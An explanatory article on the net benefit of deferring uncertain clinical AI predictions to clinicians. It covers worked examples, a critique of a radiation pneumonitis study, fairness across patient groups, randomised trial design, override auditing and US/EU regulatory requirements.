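Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the threshold is 10%. A model recommends treatment for 80 of them and for 180 patients without the disease. The hospital considers deferring the 200 patients with the most uncertain predictions, who include 20 of the true positives and 90 of the false positives.

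| Who decides | Patients scored | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, for everyone | 1,000 | 80 | 180 | 0.060 |
| Model, leaving out the uncertain patients | 800 | 60 | 90 | 0.0625 |
| Model for 800, clinicians for 200 | 1,000 | 72 | 135 | 0.057 |

Leaving out the 200 patients raises the average net benefit per patient from 0.060 to 0.0625 without helping anyone. The other 800 get the same treatment as before. Their average is higher only because the model's net benefit was lower among the 200, at 0.050.

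Someone still has to decide whether to treat the 200 deferred patients. In the last row, clinicians find 12 true positives among them and treat 45 patients without the disease. The net benefit is 0.035 per deferred patient, which lowers the net benefit across all 1,000 patients to 0.057. The hospital would have done better to let the model decide, even without counting the clinicians' time. With the same 45 false positives, the clinicians would have needed 15 true positives to match the model.

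The clinicians avoid 45 needless treatments but miss 8 more patients with the disease. At a threshold of 10%, missing those 8 patients is as bad as giving 72 needless treatments, which outweighs the 45 avoided. Accuracy still rises from 80.0% to 83.7%, because it counts both kinds of error equally.

Some published measures leave out the deferred patients by definition. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calculates "selective accuracy" among the predictions its system accepts automatically, and "risk reduction" as the fall in the number of errors among them. A system that deferred every case would have a risk reduction of 100%, and one that deferred a random fifth of cases would have about 20%. The paper also calculates coverage, the share of cases accepted, which shows how much the system deferred but not what happened to the deferred patients.

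*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* instead scores the whole pathway. The researchers increased the share of cases that the program handled alone in steps of 10% and compared the pathway's sensitivity with that of the radiologists. They accepted a fall in specificity of 5 or 10 percentage points in exchange for less work, but no fall in sensitivity. The threshold determines whether that is a good exchange. Among 1,000 men without significant cancer, a 10-point fall means 100 more false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, these are as bad as 11 missed cancers.

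A test should also include the simplest alternatives. In the mammography study by Ahmadinejad and colleagues, letting the program decide the cases that radiologists were uncertain about raised the C statistic from 0.83 to 0.84. Letting it decide every case gave 0.86, although that estimate was too imprecise to show that this was better. If the study had compared the rule for uncertain cases only with unaided radiologists, the rule would have looked like the best choice.

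### The radiation pneumonitis study

Radiation pneumonitis is lung inflammation that can follow radiotherapy to the chest. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict it from the planning CT scan and the planned radiation dose. They tested the network on 416 patients from a lung cancer trial and a second group from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York.

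The researchers drew decision curves for all the patients, then again without the most uncertain quarter or third. Net benefit was higher among the patients who remained. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that selecting patients by uncertainty may improve clinical decisions, but the same thing happened in the 1,000-patient example when no decision had improved. If a hospital deferred a quarter of its patients, the result for everyone would be

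net benefit = 0.75 × (net benefit among the patients kept) + 0.25 × (net benefit among the patients deferred)

The study doesn't estimate the second part, because no clinician decided what to do for the excluded patients. The remaining patients were probably also easier to classify, because the network's uncertainty, like entropy, was greatest when the predicted risk was near 50%.

The study has better evidence for collecting more information. Adding a CT scan taken after radiotherapy raised the C statistic from 0.88 to 0.95 in the Mount Sinai patients and reduced the typical epistemic uncertainty by about 40%. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonitis fell from 52% to 1%, and the patient did not develop it. But the later scan can't help doctors choose the radiation dose, and it may already show the first signs of inflammation.

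An uncertainty rule can miss someone who needs the scan. Another of the study's three example patients had a predicted risk of 14% before the scan and 94% after it, and did develop pneumonitis. The pre-scan prediction for this patient was the least uncertain of the three, so a hospital that offered the extra scan only to patients with the most uncertain predictions might not have offered it to this one.

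Yang and colleagues acknowledge that decision curves don't establish clinical effectiveness. They have not yet tested whether the network changes clinicians' decisions or improves patients' outcomes.

### Who gets deferred

Riley and colleagues point out that risk estimates are more uncertain for people who were poorly represented in the training data, so a rule based on uncertainty will tend to defer these patients more often. As a result, they may get more attention from a specialist or just wait longer.

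Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority group, and the rule defers 50 of them but only 150 of the other 900. In the example, deferral lowered net benefit by an average of 0.015 per deferred patient (0.050 − 0.035). If the reduction is the same in both groups, the average loss is 0.0075 per minority patient and 0.0025 per patient in the rest of the population. If clinicians improved the decisions by the same amount instead, minority patients would gain three times as much on average as everyone else.

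Equalizing deferral rates would not solve this, because either the model would have to decide for more of the minority patients, whose risks it estimates poorly, or clinicians would have to review more patients who don't need review. It is better to compare the results of the whole pathway in each group, including missed disease, needless treatment and waiting time.

The hospital should also check how many deferred patients actually see a clinician. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes an eye-screening service in which 89.1% of patients with confirmed disease that needed referral completed the referral, so about one in nine did not. If patients in one group find it harder to attend, a rule that defers them more often could harm them even when the specialists make excellent decisions.

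Small numbers can make these comparisons impossible. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports an audit of 1,230 skin lesions at a British hospital trust. Only 16 came from patients recorded as Asian and 4 from patients recorded as African, and ethnicity was unknown for 195. Even if the program had made no mistakes on the 16 lesions from Asian patients, its true error rate for that group could plausibly have been as high as 17%. Several hospitals would have to pool their records to estimate the rate more precisely.

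### Designing the trial

The hospital should settle the rule before the test begins and write down the treatment threshold, the uncertainty signal and its cut-off, who will receive the deferred cases, what information they will see and how soon they must decide. If researchers try many cut-offs and report only the best one, part of the apparent gain will be due to luck.

The program should then run silently on real patients' cases, with its recommendations hidden from everyone. This shows how many cases the rule would defer, in which groups and at what times of day. It can also catch a badly chosen cut-off before it affects care, as it did with Google's mammography program.

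During the silent run, researchers can compare the clinicians' usual decisions with the model's recommendations for the same patients, but they can't learn how clinicians would respond if told that the model had deferred. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred than they had without AI. The next step should therefore be a randomised trial.

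Randomising everyone would be wasteful, because most patients get the same care with or without the rule. A better design applies the rule to every patient and randomises only those whose cases it would defer to a clinician. Clinicians see the model's recommendation as usual for half of these patients and no recommendation for the other half. In a third group, clinicians could see both the recommendation and the uncertainty signal.

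*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) notes that an observed net benefit is subject to random variation. In the 1,000-patient example, the difference between 0.060 and 0.057 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a trial that randomised everyone would need about 260,000 patients. A trial that randomised only the deferred patients would need only about 11,500, and the hospital could find them by running the model on about 57,000 people. Comparing both decisions for the same patients, as in the silent run, might need as few as 7,500 people.

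Randomising individual patients works less well if deferrals take up so much staff time that other patients get worse care. Researchers could then randomise whole clinics, or switch the rule on and off in randomly chosen weeks.

A randomised trial can also show whether acting on a correct prediction helps. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in women who had been treated for ovarian cancer. Some restarted treatment as soon as the blood marker CA125 rose, while others waited until they had symptoms or other clinical signs of a relapse. Starting earlier did not improve overall survival. A net-benefit calculation could have counted each early warning as a true positive, because it assumes that treatment helps. Liu and colleagues found little evidence on overrides, false alarms or patients' outcomes for AI that tracks ovarian health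 over time.

### Recording and judging overrides

For each override, the hospital should record the model version, the predicted risk, the uncertainty signal, the recommendation, the clinician's action and reason, and the patient's outcome. To judge the overrides, it also needs the same details for cases where the clinician followed the model, so that it can compare the two groups.

The reason for an override affects how to judge it. If a doctor says that sedation lowered a patient's coma score, a colleague can check the notes the same day. If a woman declines surgery because she fears it more than most people do, finding cancer later doesn't show that the override was wrong, because her threshold for surgery was higher. Outcomes are most informative when the clinician simply thought that the predicted risk was too high or too low.

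Counting how often clinicians turned out to be right can be misleading. Suppose the clinicians in the 1,000-patient example treated only patients whom the model would also have treated. In that case, they overrode 53 of its 110 recommendations to treat deferred patients. Of those 53 patients, 45 did not have the disease, so 85% of the overrides look correct. But the other 8, or 15%, did have it. That is above the 10% threshold, so on average these overrides did more harm than good.

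Hoessly's comparison with the threshold, t, works better here. The disease should be less common than t among patients whom clinicians leave untreated against the model's advice, and more common than t among those they treat against its advice.

This check requires knowing whether each patient had the disease, whatever the clinician did. An equivalent check is often impossible for preventive treatment, because nobody can observe how the same patient does both with and without the drug. Most patients in the rivaroxaban trial avoided another clot even on placebo, so a good result after a doctor prescribes the drug against a model's advice is weak evidence that the override was right.

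Comparing patients whose doctors overrode the model with patients whose doctors followed it isn't enough to tell whether overriding helps. Doctors may override the model because a patient looks unusually ill, and such patients may do worse whichever treatment they get.

For diagnostic decisions, a hospital can check a random sample of the cases that would normally get no further attention. In the eye-screening service, specialists reviewed cases that the program had not referred and found a false-negative rate of 1.1%. Specialists can review an image later, but they can't observe how a patient would have responded to a treatment the patient never received. For treatments, the hospital could instead ask patients close to the threshold whether they would agree to randomisation, since leaving the choice to chance does them little harm on average.

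### Drift and workload after the trial

A rule that passes a trial can fail later if the patients, the equipment or the software changes. Each month, the hospital can check whether the disease rate is still above t among patients the model flags for treatment and below t among the others. A sudden rise in deferrals may mean that a new scanner is producing unfamiliar images. When the manufacturer updates the model, as happened with Transpara, the hospital should repeat the silent run.

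Successful treatment can make a good model look wrong. If a drug prevents 81% of clots, about 2% of patients with an untreated risk of 10% will have a clot while taking it. If a developer retrained the model on those patients' records without accounting for the drug, the model would predict a low risk for similar patients and might stop recommending the treatment that kept them well.

The hospital also needs to track how many cases clinicians receive, how long each one takes and how long patients wait. If each review takes ten minutes, deferring 200 of 1,000 patients takes about 33 hours of clinicians' time. A growing backlog makes each deferral more harmful, so a cut-off that worked during the trial may later send clinicians too many cases.

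### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Under both US guidance and EU law, clinicians should be able to disagree with the software, but neither the US recommendations nor the EU articles on information and oversight specify an uncertainty interval for each patient. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends meeting this condition by pointing out relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted inputs, and describing the validation results, including any groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. Software that supports urgent decisions or analyses medical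 images doesn't qualify for the exemption. In the EU, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, state their accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it, and build in automatic logging. The people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, provides for the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.
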